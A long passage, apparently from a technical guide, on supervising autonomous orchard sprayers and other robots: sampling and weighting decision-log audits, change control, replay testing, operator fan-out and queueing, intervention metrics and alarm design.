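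1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The reviewer finds no mistakes on about three days out of four. Raising the chance of finding at least one to 95% would mean reviewing about 3,000 records, which would take about five hours. The 2% error rate in the earlier example would be much easier to notice, since 300 records would contain about six mistakes.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that the sprayer is working well. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. This "rule of three" comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample:

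(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 300 records, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%, which would mean 576 wrong decisions a day. The actual rate in this example is a tenth of that. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that using the formula for this limit to assign frequencies can make side effects nobody saw in trials look more common than they are.

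The same review applies the rule to subgroups, where the limit is much higher. If the sprayer makes 5% of its decisions beside the path or the stream, a random sample of 300 includes about 15 of them. That is too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives a limit of 18%. Ten clean days in a row would lower the overall limit to 0.1%, as long as the software, settings and orchard stayed much the same.

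Reviewers therefore read more of the records where an error is likelier or would cost more. Choices with low confidence, or close to a limit, are likelier to be wrong. Rare kinds of decision, such as restarting after a fault, barely appear in a random sample. Decisions beside the stream belong on the list even if they are as accurate as the rest, because a mistake there does more damage. Suppose these categories cover 2,880 of the day's decisions, or 5%, and contain 40 of the 58 wrong ones. The reviewer could divide the 300 records in several ways:

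| Flagged records read | Ordinary records read | Chance of finding a wrong decision | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (purely random) | 285 | 26% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 75 | 225 | 67% | 0.13 percentage points |
| 200 | 100 | 94% | 0.18 percentage points |

Reading mostly flagged records is by far the best way to find mistakes, but it estimates the overall error rate no better than a random sample does. The 75/225 split is close to Neyman allocation, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes as putting more of the budget where the results vary most. The 200/100 split is the better choice for a farm that mainly wants to find and fix faults.

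The reviewer can't simply add up the mistakes afterwards. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that using information from a model to choose its test cases biases the result. Say the reviewer finds three wrong decisions among the 200 flagged records and none among the 100 others. Dividing 3 by 300 gives 1%, ten times the true rate. But each flagged record stands for 2,880 ÷ 200 = 14.4 decisions and each ordinary one for about 547, so the proper estimate is

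3 × 14.4 + 0 × 547 ≈ 43 wrong decisions, or 0.075%

This correction is called inverse-probability weighting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes its use in audits that send people the cases where a model is least certain. The corrected figure is still uncertain, since a single mistake among the ordinary records would have raised it to about 590.

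In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested a more refined version on six datasets. They divided the cases into groups, favoured those with high uncertainty scores within each group, and weighted the results. On one company's data, where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. The equivalent was about 1,300 random labels when they used groups alone and about 2,100 when they used scores alone.

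The gain depends on how informative the scores are. On a small set of breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups made it better than random. None of the data came from robots, whose confidence scores may be less informative. In the CoreSense tests, an AI model was often confident but wrong about real images, which is a good reason to include some records chosen at random in every audit.

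### Judging a decision

If mud on the lens made leaves look like bare branches, a reviewer will see bare branches in the stored image too, so some of the audit has to happen outdoors. The operator could walk to ten randomly chosen trees each day, before the sprayer returns to them, and compare the leaves with the records. The rest of the records can be checked against the tank weights and weather readings described earlier.

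Over time, reviewers also start agreeing with the robot by default. On average, the robot is wrong in only 0.3 of the 300 random records, so a reviewer who always clicks "agree" is right 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner. Hiding the robot's choice and confidence until reviewers have entered their own answer helps prevent this.

The farm can measure how often the reviewer misses errors by adding records with known errors to the sample. If the reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the catch rate is 70%, and finding no other errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. The planted errors have to be about as subtle as real ones, or the estimated catch rate will be too high.

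Hindsight can make reviewers too harsh, because people who know that an event ended badly tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose the sprayer treats a tree in a measured wind of 3.4 m/s, within its limit, and a gust carries spray onto a walker. A reviewer who has read the complaint may call the decision reckless, even though the sprayer made hundreds of identical decisions that morning. It is fairer to mix the record with several uneventful ones from the same hour and hide the outcomes from the reviewer. If the reviewer can't pick out the bad one, the planner did nothing unusual, and the farm should check the wind limit or the position of the wind gauge.

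Some logs go unread, which leaves the sprayer constrained only by its operating limits, like the lawnmower behind its boundary wire. A person already has to renew the sprayer's action budget at each refill, so the software could refuse the first renewal of the day until somebody has reviewed the previous day's sample. An operator in a hurry may click through 300 records in two minutes, but the planted errors would expose this.

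### Finding the cause

Reviewers can rarely find the cause of an error from one wrong decision, but they may find it from several. Suppose that in two weeks of October they find 12 trees that the sprayer wrongly skipped, nine of them in the last hour of the eight-hour shift. That hour contains an eighth of the decisions and three-quarters of the errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The low sun could be dazzling the camera, or dust could be building up on the lens during the day. If the records show that the errors disappear on cloudy afternoons, the sun is the likelier cause. If they disappear after somebody cleans the lens at lunchtime, it is probably the dust.

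Software can do some of this sorting. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used language models to explain individual failures and then group the recurring ones. It covered robot arms doing kitchen tasks, dashcam videos of crashes, and robots navigating offices. Only the kitchen tasks had expert-made categories for comparison. The groups for the other two were judged on whether they made sense and helped with later work, such as monitoring. Such groups give an operator a useful starting point, but the operator still has to check the cause on the machine.

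There is little evidence on whether logs help people find causes, and most of it comes from staged accidents. In the exoskeleton exercise, Winfield and colleagues used two volunteer investigators who knew the type of robot but not the scenario. The investigators were confident about the power loss but not about the alleged push.

The team, which included no exoskeleton specialist, had trouble understanding even the data it had from the muscle sensors and control system, and asked for a tool that could plot trends or play the events back. Two of its four recommendations were about the machine. It should not freeze under load when the power fails, and it should sound an alarm if the muscle sensors stop working. The other two were about people, and a log of motor positions wouldn't have led anybody to them. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from the wearer, and a manager's instruction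 to stop work should be binding.

Nobody investigated the same accident without the log, so the exercise can't show how much the log added. The original plan, in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020), also lacked this comparison, because it gave a single team both the recorded data and the written testimony. In the earlier care-robot exercise, according to Winfield's blog, the investigators reached the right answer even though the witnesses were not always reliable. That suggests the data helped, but it is a single case.

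*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a better way to measure this. Participants look at robot failures through one of four interfaces, including one without a written narration of events. They identify when the failure happened and explain it, and the researchers measure accuracy and time for each task. A supplier could run the same test on its log viewer with a few dozen old failures.

Early explanations can be wrong even when investigators have data. Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test site in Oregon on 16 December 2024. DroneXL (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that a software update had made their altitude sensors more vulnerable to the light rain that day. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no rain in the area. The NTSB record reproduced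 in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication, caused by a recent software update, that led to a loss of engine power, so a ban on flying in rain would not have fixed the fault.

People will also be less forthcoming if they expect punishment. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, describes CAST, a method for finding out how and why an accident happened without assigning blame. If an operator raised the wind limit to finish before forecast rain, dismissing that operator would leave the next one with the same limit and the same pressure to finish. But the records in *AUDITA* are also meant for use in liability and insurance claims, and a farm's log could be used the same way, so operators have some reason to be guarded.

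### What to change and who may change it

If low sun is the cause, a hood over the camera may be the cheapest fix. The farm could also lower the score at which the sprayer treats a tree, add a rule that the sprayer works the shaded rows last, close the affected rows in the afternoon, or ask the supplier to retrain the foliage model. These changes carry different risks, so different people should control them.

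An operator can reasonably change the order of the rows or adjust a spraying threshold within a range the supplier has tested. The person responsible for the site's risk assessment should control the zones and the limits on wind, speed and slope. The supplier should make any changes to the foliage model or the runtime monitor, because a farm can't tell what else a retrained network will do differently. The law may also stop a farm from altering some safety settings.

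Widening a limit should require approval from a second person, preferably someone who isn't under pressure to finish the spraying. Anyone should be able to tighten a limit without approval. The approval process has to be quick, or people will bypass it, as the researcher in the laboratory campaign did.

Regulators use a slower version of this arrangement for robotaxis. According to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026), companies use its advice letter process both to start a driverless passenger service and to modify it later. That process would be excessive for changing a spraying threshold, but it is a reasonable precedent for changes that expose the public to new risks.

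Each change needs a new version number, a written reason, the name of the person who approved it, and a way to restore the previous version. The farm should also make one change at a time. If it fits the camera hood and lowers the threshold on the same morning, it won't know which change stopped the errors. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) applies the same kind of record-keeping to testing, with software that automatically links every result to the scenario and robot configuration that produced it, including obstacle positions and random seeds, so that other people can reconstruct the test.

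### Replaying old records

Before releasing a change, an engineer can feed stored inputs to the new version and compare its choices with the recorded ones. Drone developers already do this. *System-wide Replay*, from the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, explains how to rerun a recorded flight through the software with different settings, either from the start or from a chosen moment. ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* describes a similar tool for another autopilot. The tool can also confirm that a change has had no effect where it should have none. In one example, all 30,166 messages from the new code matched the originals.

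The sprayer's engineer should start by running the old version on the recorded inputs. If it doesn't reproduce the recorded decisions, something is missing from the records and any comparison with a new version will be unreliable. Suppose it does reproduce them, and the farm wants to lower the spraying threshold from a score of 0.5 to 0.4. Over ten working days the sprayer made 576,000 decisions, and the new threshold changes 500 of them from skip to spray. A reviewer can read all 500 in 50 minutes. If 380 are leafy trees and 120 are bare patches, the change removes 380 errors and adds 120. If 0.1% of all decisions were wrong under the old threshold, the number of errors falls from 576 to 316.

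Reading only the decisions that a new threshold changes saves time, because the other decisions have the same errors as before. The engineer should choose the threshold using one week's records and test it on another week's, since a threshold tuned to particular trees will look better on those trees than on others.

Testing some changes requires more data than the decision log holds. The stored scores are enough to test a new threshold, but testing a new foliage model requires the images, and the farm keeps only some of those after two weeks. Testing a new position filter requires the raw sensor readings. According to PX4's manual, these should be recorded at full rate, and gaps in a recording harm the replay. The sprayer saves a position estimate twice a second, which isn't enough to replay the drift beside the barn. To test a new filter on that drift, the farm would have to switch on full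 recording and drive the sprayer past the barn again.

Another, more basic limit of replay is that a different choice would have changed what happened next. This hardly matters for the valve, since spraying one tree doesn't change the camera's view of the next, though it may use up the action budget sooner. It matters much more for changes to driving. If a new version travels at 1 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, after a minute it would be 30 m behind the recorded sprayer, and the stored images would show the wrong trees.

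Replaying recorded traffic can give misleading results when testing self-driving cars. In *AETHER* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested four driving models in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. When the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that wasn't the model's fault. In nearly all of these, a replayed vehicle rear-ended a test car that had left its recorded path. When the other vehicles could brake, the number of such collisions fell to nine. Collisions that were the model's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance.

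The four models ranked in the same order under both methods, so simple replay may still be good enough for choosing between versions. Replay is much worse at estimating how often a version will crash, or why. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) also found many collisions when a car departed from the recording and the traffic did not react. Among the traffic simulators it tested, those that matched recorded driving most closely weren't always the best at reacting to something new.

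Errors can also compound. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises tests that start from recorded positions for missing this, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) notes that a path that looks reasonable beside the recorded one may lead to a different outcome once the vehicle has replanned several times. A sprayer that steers 5 cm too far left at each correction would look nearly perfect if the replay returned it to the recorded path every half second.

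One remedy is to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and generate new images as the vehicle moves, but those images get worse with distance from the recorded route. Li and colleagues found that one model could stray 2 m sideways, and another 3 m, before its detection of other road users suffered. In 36% of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic, the car was outside these limits, so poor images may have contributed. A farm still needs to test changes to steering or speed in the orchard, with water in the tank.

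### Releasing a change and moving the limits

Two Amazon drones crashed four minutes apart while the company was testing a software upgrade. It is safer for an operator with several machines to update one first, run it over ordinary ground, and check its records before updating the rest. That trial has to include the conditions the change is meant to handle, so three cloudy days are not enough to test a fix for low sun.

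Two or more wrong decisions in a day's random sample of 300 are a sensible trigger for returning to the old version while somebody investigates. If the error rate is still 0.1%, this will happen on only about 4% of days, which means about one false alarm a month. If the rate has risen to 1%, it will happen on 80% of days.

Widening a limit is harder to justify from the log, because the log has no examples of operation beyond that limit. Suppose the farm wants to raise the wind limit from 4 to 5 m/s. The monitor has blocked every spray between those speeds, so even thousands of clean records from calmer weather don't show where the spray would go in stronger wind. Somebody has to run supervised trials at those speeds, with water in the tank and cards along the footpath that change colour when droplets land on them.

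Counting incidents in such trials would take too long. In the earlier cost example, stopping was worthwhile once the chance of spraying the path exceeded 0.2%. Showing that the chance is below that figure takes 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 passes without an incident, or 75 days at 20 passes a day. Measuring how far the droplets travel is quicker. If they never get more than halfway to the path in 50 passes, the farm learns much more than it would from recording only that those passes had no incidents.

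Waymo (2025), which runs robotaxis, uses twelve criteria to decide whether its system is ready, because it holds that no single measure can establish safety. In testimony to the US Senate, Waymo said it judges readiness for a specific vehicle configuration, operational design domain (ODD) and scale of mileage. A farm can also judge readiness for specific conditions and scale, without adopting the twelve criteria. A good record on level rows in dry weather supports more work of that kind, but not a move onto wet slopes or an increase from one sprayer to ten.

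Such checks don't catch everything. The trucking publication TTNews reports that Waymo's cars failed to stop for parked school buses in several incidents in Austin, which led the company to file a voluntary software recall. Limits therefore need to be much easier to tighten than to widen:

| | Widening a limit | Narrowing a limit |
|---|---|---|
| When | The limit often blocks useful work, and trials show a comfortable margin beyond it | After one serious event, a breached buffer, an unexplained conflict between sensors, or an audit alarm |
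| Who decides | Two people, one with no stake in finishing the job | Anybody on site |
| How far | One limit at a time, in small steps | As far as necessary, on every machine that shares the software or map |
| How long | Two weeks, then it lapses unless reviewers renew it | Until somebody has found the cause and tested a remedy |

The entry about every machine matters because identical robots can repeat each other's mistakes. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same stationary crane in Arizona. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon paused deliveries in the area and planned to resume them two days after the collisions. An aircraft owners' association quoted by FLYING argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate a systemic problem. Whatever the cause, a rule that closed the area to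 other drones after the first collision might have prevented the second.

### When review comes too late

People read the logs only after the harm is done, so logs can't prevent the first mistake, but reading them can prevent most of the repeats. That delay is tolerable for errors the farm can undo. If each of the 58 wrong decisions a day costs 30p to put right, a fault found the next day costs about £17 and one found after ten working days costs about £174.

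Many errors can be corrected only for a limited time. If the sprayer misses a tree's fungicide treatment on Monday, the tree may be fine if it is treated by Wednesday, but it may be infected by Friday. A weekly review could find the error too late to save the tree. The farm should therefore review the robot's decisions often enough to find the most urgent mistakes and correct them in time.

Other harms build up slowly. A 2% overdose of a copper fungicide does little damage in one day, but copper stays in the soil, and years of overdosing may be impossible to reverse. Somebody can catch the overdose before the harm is serious by adding up the logged doses over the season. Reading individual records wouldn't reveal the problem, since each would look almost right.

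The objection is strongest where one action does permanent harm, such as injuring a walker or poisoning the stream. Near misses may still warn reviewers. A sprayer that has stopped 20 cm from the bank three times has harmed nothing yet, and the farm can widen the buffer that evening. But an accident may come without a near miss, or too soon after one for anybody to act, so these risks need limits, physical barriers or a person's approval beforehand. In Oregon the second drone fell four minutes after the first, which was enough time for an automatic rule to have grounded it but too little for a daily review.

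## What operators do while the robots work

Log review is for problems that can wait until the next day, but a sprayer stopped by a branch across its row needs help the same morning. An operator therefore has to be on duty while the robots work. One operator can look after several robots, and the number depends on how often the robots need help, how long each request takes and how many requests arrive together.

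### A shift

Suppose the farm now has ten sprayers. Before releasing them, the operator reads the notes from the last shift, compares the forecast with the wind limit, and checks that every machine has the current limits file, a clean lens and a working emergency stop. Releasing the sprayers a few minutes apart helps, because machines that start together run out of chemical together. Refilling can be the biggest job of the day. If each sprayer refills once an hour and somebody has to stand beside it for five minutes, ten sprayers take up 50 minutes of that person's hour, not counting time spent on requests for help.

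Most messages during the shift need no action. A finished row, for example, can change colour on a map. A request for help should include the reason for the stop, a recent image, the robot's position and its error, and the actions the robot could take next. For the fallen branch, the actions might be skipping the rest of the row or returning to the yard. The runtime monitor should also check the operator's answer, since a person looking through one camera can misjudge the distance to the stream. If nobody answers before the deadline, the robot carries out its fallback.

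The operator also needs to be able to stop one machine or all of them without first working out what is wrong. A stop command may not get through the trees, so each sprayer needs a stop button that anyone nearby can press.

Restarting a robot needs more care than stopping it, because people walk up to a stationary machine and a remote camera may not show somebody crouching beside a sprayer's nozzles. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo lets only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, move a stopped robotaxi. A farm could let a remote operator restart a sprayer after a routine pause, but require somebody to be beside the machine when it restarts after a collision or an emergency stop.

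At the end of the shift, the two operators go through the live map together. The outgoing operator points out stopped machines, unanswered requests, temporary limits and unexplained alerts. The incoming operator then accepts each sprayer in the software, so that someone is always responsible for it. Anything that protects people should already be in the limits file, because a tired operator may forget to mention it. For example, if a contractor is pruning in row twelve, that row has to be closed to the sprayers in the file.

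Large fleets split this work between people. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a fleet manager who watches for abnormalities across many vehicles, a remote operator who helps one vehicle at a time, and a field operator who goes to the vehicle when remote help fails. In a small fleet, the fleet manager may also take over a vehicle. On a farm with ten sprayers, one person may do all three jobs, and while that person is freeing one sprayer from mud, nobody is available to help the other nine.

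### How many robots one person can look after

The usual estimate dates from 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

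fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a sprayer runs for 10 minutes unaided and each request takes 30 seconds, fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21. The operator spends 30 seconds on each of 21 sprayers in turn and gets back to the first one just as its 10 minutes run out.

A higher fan-out doesn't always get more work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. At half speed the sprayer might run for 20 minutes between requests, which would raise fan-out to 41. But 41 sprayers at half speed treat slightly fewer trees than 21 at full speed.

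The figure of 21 is a ceiling, because it assumes that the requests arrive one after another with no overlap. Real requests arrive at random. A sprayer that needs 30 seconds of help after every 10 minutes of work needs help for a share *p* = 30 ÷ 630, or about 4.8%, of the time. With ten sprayers calling independently, the chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ ≈ 8%

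Even this is optimistic for a single operator, since it treats each sprayer as if somebody helped it immediately. In practice the second sprayer has to wait, and a third may stop in the meantime. The standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines allows for this. It assumes that running times and request lengths vary randomly around their averages of 10 minutes and 30 seconds, and it puts the share of time with two or more stopped sprayers at 19% for a fleet of ten. For different fleet sizes it gives these results:

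| Sprayers | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Sprayers working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7 seconds | 4.7 |
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds | 9.2 |
| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds | 13.4 |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds | 17.4 |

Going from 15 sprayers to 21 adds six machines but only four machines' worth of work, and it more than doubles the wait. Fifteen sprayers is also close to a limit on operators' workload. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse.

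Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a sprayer typically waits 30 seconds before the operator turns to it, fan-out drops from 21 to 600 ÷ 60 + 1 = 11. The waiting time includes time spent in a queue and any time before the operator realises the robot needs attention.

Operators can't handle every request from a field robot from a screen. Suppose 19 requests in 20 take 30 seconds, and the other requires a 20-minute trip into the orchard. The average request then takes 88.5 seconds, and fan-out falls to about 8. Reducing the number of trips would help this farm far more than a faster interface would. When trips are unavoidable, their order matters. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) simulates a farm where one supervisor travels between stalled weeding robots, and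 compares ways of choosing which to visit next. One simple rule is to go wherever the immediate gain is largest, but this can leave the supervisor far from the next breakdown.

### When they all call at once

It is convenient to assume that robots call for help independently, but they often don't. Ten sprayers in the same orchard face the same wind and low sun, and rely on the same satellite correction service. If that service fails, all ten stop within seconds, and an operator who spends 30 seconds on each call takes four and a half minutes to get to the last one.

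Waymo had a much larger version of this problem during a power cut in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. An average measured on ordinary days would have been little help in predicting the backlog.

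Stopped vehicles can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others that day, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. It warns that remote assistance may struggle with this if it treats each vehicle as independent. Two sprayers stuck nose to tail in a row also need to be freed in the right order, and a queue that serves the oldest request first may send the operator to the wrong one.

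When one cause stops several robots, the best remedy is to let the operator answer once for the whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, explains that the effort of commanding robots one by one grows in proportion to their number, whereas a single command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them. If the wind has stopped all ten sprayers, the operator needs to type "wait until it drops" only once. A group command should never be able to override a limit, because the same mistake would then reach every machine.

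### Estimates from experiments and fleets

In early experiments, the practical limit was about ten robots per operator, or fewer. Cummings and Mitchell review simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in simulated search tasks, but that the plateau depends heavily on the task and some tasks have none.

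*FleetScape* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a fleet of inspection drones, using times measured in three pilot studies. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Clearing a drone for take-off after charging took 5 seconds, steering one by hand took 38 and replanning a route took 51. Half the interactions were take-offs, so the average interaction took between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of nine to twelve.

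Companies now report more robots per operator. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not every car is on the road at once, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 active cars. The assistants also give advice rather than drive, which keeps requests short. This is consistent with the older experiments, since the formula gives 43 robots per operator when each robot runs without help for 42 times as long as a request takes.

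Robots may still have to wait for an operator whose average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is scaled up from measurements of a single robot, and the paper cautions that such averages do not establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

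### What "99.2% without help" means

In Seoul, the food delivery company Woowa Brothers runs more than 20 pavement robots around a shop in the Gangnam district. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the robots work 14 hours a day and together drive more than 7,000 km a month autonomously. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the launch in February 2025. The company credits its monitoring system. Operators used to have to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a specific task only when a robot needs help. If the figures hold up, this is an impressive move from direct supervision towards bounded autonomy.

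The figures come from a company announcement, with no published study to support them, and the headline misdescribes the main one. The robots covered 99.2% of their distance alone, which is different from completing 99.2% of journeys alone. If a person controlled the robot for 16 metres of every 2 km delivery, the distance figure would still be 99.2%, but every journey would involve human help.

The percentage also doesn't show how many times people intervene. If the robots drive about 7,000 km a month, people assist with roughly 56 km of it. At 100 metres per intervention, that would be 560 interventions a month, or one every 12.5 km. At 5 metres each, it would be 11,200, or one every 625 metres. The announcement gives neither the number of interventions nor the reasons for them. A few metres of assistance could mean helping a robot past a badly parked scooter or stopping one from rolling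 in front of a bus.

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) is much more informative because it gives the count for every mission. The team sent a 50 kg four-legged robot to map trees on 16 missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK. One person planned and supervised each mission. A second, the safety operator, followed the robot with a remote control and stepped in to prevent collisions or get it out of dead ends. The robot operated on its own for more than 80% of the distance and more than 90% of the time.

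The missions had 67 interventions in total over about 170 minutes and 4.1 km, or one every two and a half minutes and every 62 metres. Mattamala and colleagues merged all commands within a 10-second window into one intervention; otherwise the count would have been higher. Most interventions were short, averaging about 20 seconds. Three missions had none, while on one mission in dense summer undergrowth the robot averaged only 16 metres between interventions. On a boggy site in Finland, the robot sank up to its body and the team had to end the mission. That mission had seven interventions, as did three others in which nothing comparable happened.

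The forest figures show how the fan-out formula can mislead. The robot ran for about 130 seconds between interventions of 20 seconds, which gives seven or eight robots per person, but the study used two people for one robot. The formula assumes that a person can leave a robot alone until it needs help. The safety operator followed this one throughout, even though most interventions came when its software couldn't find a path or wasn't making progress. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found a related problem with simulated robots in 2004. They first measured how long a robot could run before it got stuck, but this overestimated how long people left it alone, because users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early, or didn't trust them to sort out small problems.

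Unclear definitions also make robotaxi intervention figures hard to compare. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey notes that an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly stepped in about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements for more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The letter says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The two figures may count different things, since an operator who answers a car's question hasn't necessarily switched off its driving system. In 2026, the senator asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

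A farm or its supplier can avoid most of this confusion by recording several measures side by side.

| Measure | Useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance driven alone | Comparing how much driving people still do | Short interventions, and help given while the robot stands still |
| Interventions per hour or per 100 km | Tracking reliability over time | The difference between a twig and a near miss |
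| Operator minutes per robot-hour | Planning staff | Requests that arrive together |
| Share of requests answered after the deadline | Checking whether staffing copes at busy times | Problems the robot never reported |
| Interventions that prevented harm | Finding out how far safety depends on a person | Nothing obvious, but somebody has to judge each case |

The last measure is the most important for bounded autonomy. If people regularly step in to prevent a collision, the robot is under direct supervision, even if it drives long distances alone. A safety operator walked behind the forest robot on every mission, so it was directly supervised regardless of how often the operator stepped in. The Seoul robots may not be directly supervised, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

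### Attention, trust and alarms

Giving operators less to do doesn't remove the human delays. Cummings and Mitchell tested people who supervised four simulated drones on a military mission, at several levels of automation. Once they counted waiting times, the predicted number of drones one person could manage fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed attention. In a highly automated version, where operators handled only exceptions, it still fell by 36%. Applied to the ceiling of 21 sprayers, those reductions would leave about 7 and 13. The losses may be smaller in an orchard, because spraying has fewer deadlines than a military mission.

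People lose track of a system when they are overloaded or bored. Watching for something that hardly ever happens is tiring, and attention drifts. Cummings and Mitchell put the resulting delay at seconds to minutes. A sprayer travels 90 metres in one minute, so the farm can't count on a person to notice in time that the sprayer is heading for the stream.

An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but the operator still needs time to understand it. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part when one person handles many robots. The first two parts take longer as the number of robots grows and their situations differ more. In the *FleetScape* trials, pilots needed about 5 seconds to grasp the situation before taking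 manual control. A sprayer travels 7.5 metres in that time, more than three times its 2.35-metre buffer. The sprayer should therefore already be stationary, with its valve shut, when the alert reaches a person.

Olsen and Wood's users trusted their robots too little and interrupted them, which wastes time but is fairly safe. Trusting a robot too much is more dangerous. An operator who has confirmed 200 times that a sprayer's path is clear may approve the next request without looking closely at the picture. Log reviewers can fall into the same habit, and the same test works for both. While the sprayer is safely parked, the software can occasionally send the operator a stored image of a blocked path and record whether the operator spots it.

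False alarms have the reverse effect, because people learn to ignore them. Suppose the ten sprayers each make 20 passes a day beside the footpath, and one pass in 1,000 would go wrong, which is one real problem every five days. A detector that catches every problem but also raises a false alarm on 5% of good passes would produce about 50 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce that to about ten. Pointless stops also take up the operator's time. If each sprayer makes 30 a day, as in the earlier example of limits that were too tight, the operator gets 300, one every 96 seconds, and spends two and a half hours clearing them.

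It can be hard to decide when an autonomous ship's behaviour deserves an alarm. These ships are supposed to leave their planned route when they detect a hazard, so a change of course may be the correct response or the result of a faulty sensor. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied how staff in an onshore control centre could detect and diagnose dangerous deviations in time to act. The researchers defined an operational design domain (ODD) for monitoring ships near the coast, tested it in simulation and in real conditions, and ran shadow trials with maritime practitioners.

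According to its summary, the project demonstrated how onshore operators can do this, but the summary gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or response times, so it doesn't show how reliable they are. The project's most useful result is a warning that when the automation fails, people may hold the onshore operator responsible even though that person had no meaningful influence over what happened. A fair record of an incident therefore has to include when the alert arrived, what was on the operator's screen and how much time was left to act. The researchers also wanted better ways for people to add knowledge to the machine's reasoning without taking full control of the ship.

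### Alerts and staffing that help

The most effective measure is to make waiting safe. If a robot has stopped somewhere harmless, a slow answer only delays its work, and the operator can deal with requests in a sensible order. Stopping isn't harmless everywhere, though. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with driverless cars and finds that many needed first responders on the spot to contact remote assistance or disable the driving system by hand. A sprayer stopped across a public footpath could cause a similar nuisance, so its fallback should be to clear the path before stopping, if it can still move safely.

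Software should rank alerts by what happens if nobody responds, so a drone low on battery comes before a sprayer waiting in a row. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for robotaxi operators that uses compact data messages to identify which vehicles are likely to need attention and explain why. That approach would suit orchards, where a short message may get through when video can't. Software can also merge alerts with the same cause and keep routine notices silent, so that a sound always means a person has to act.

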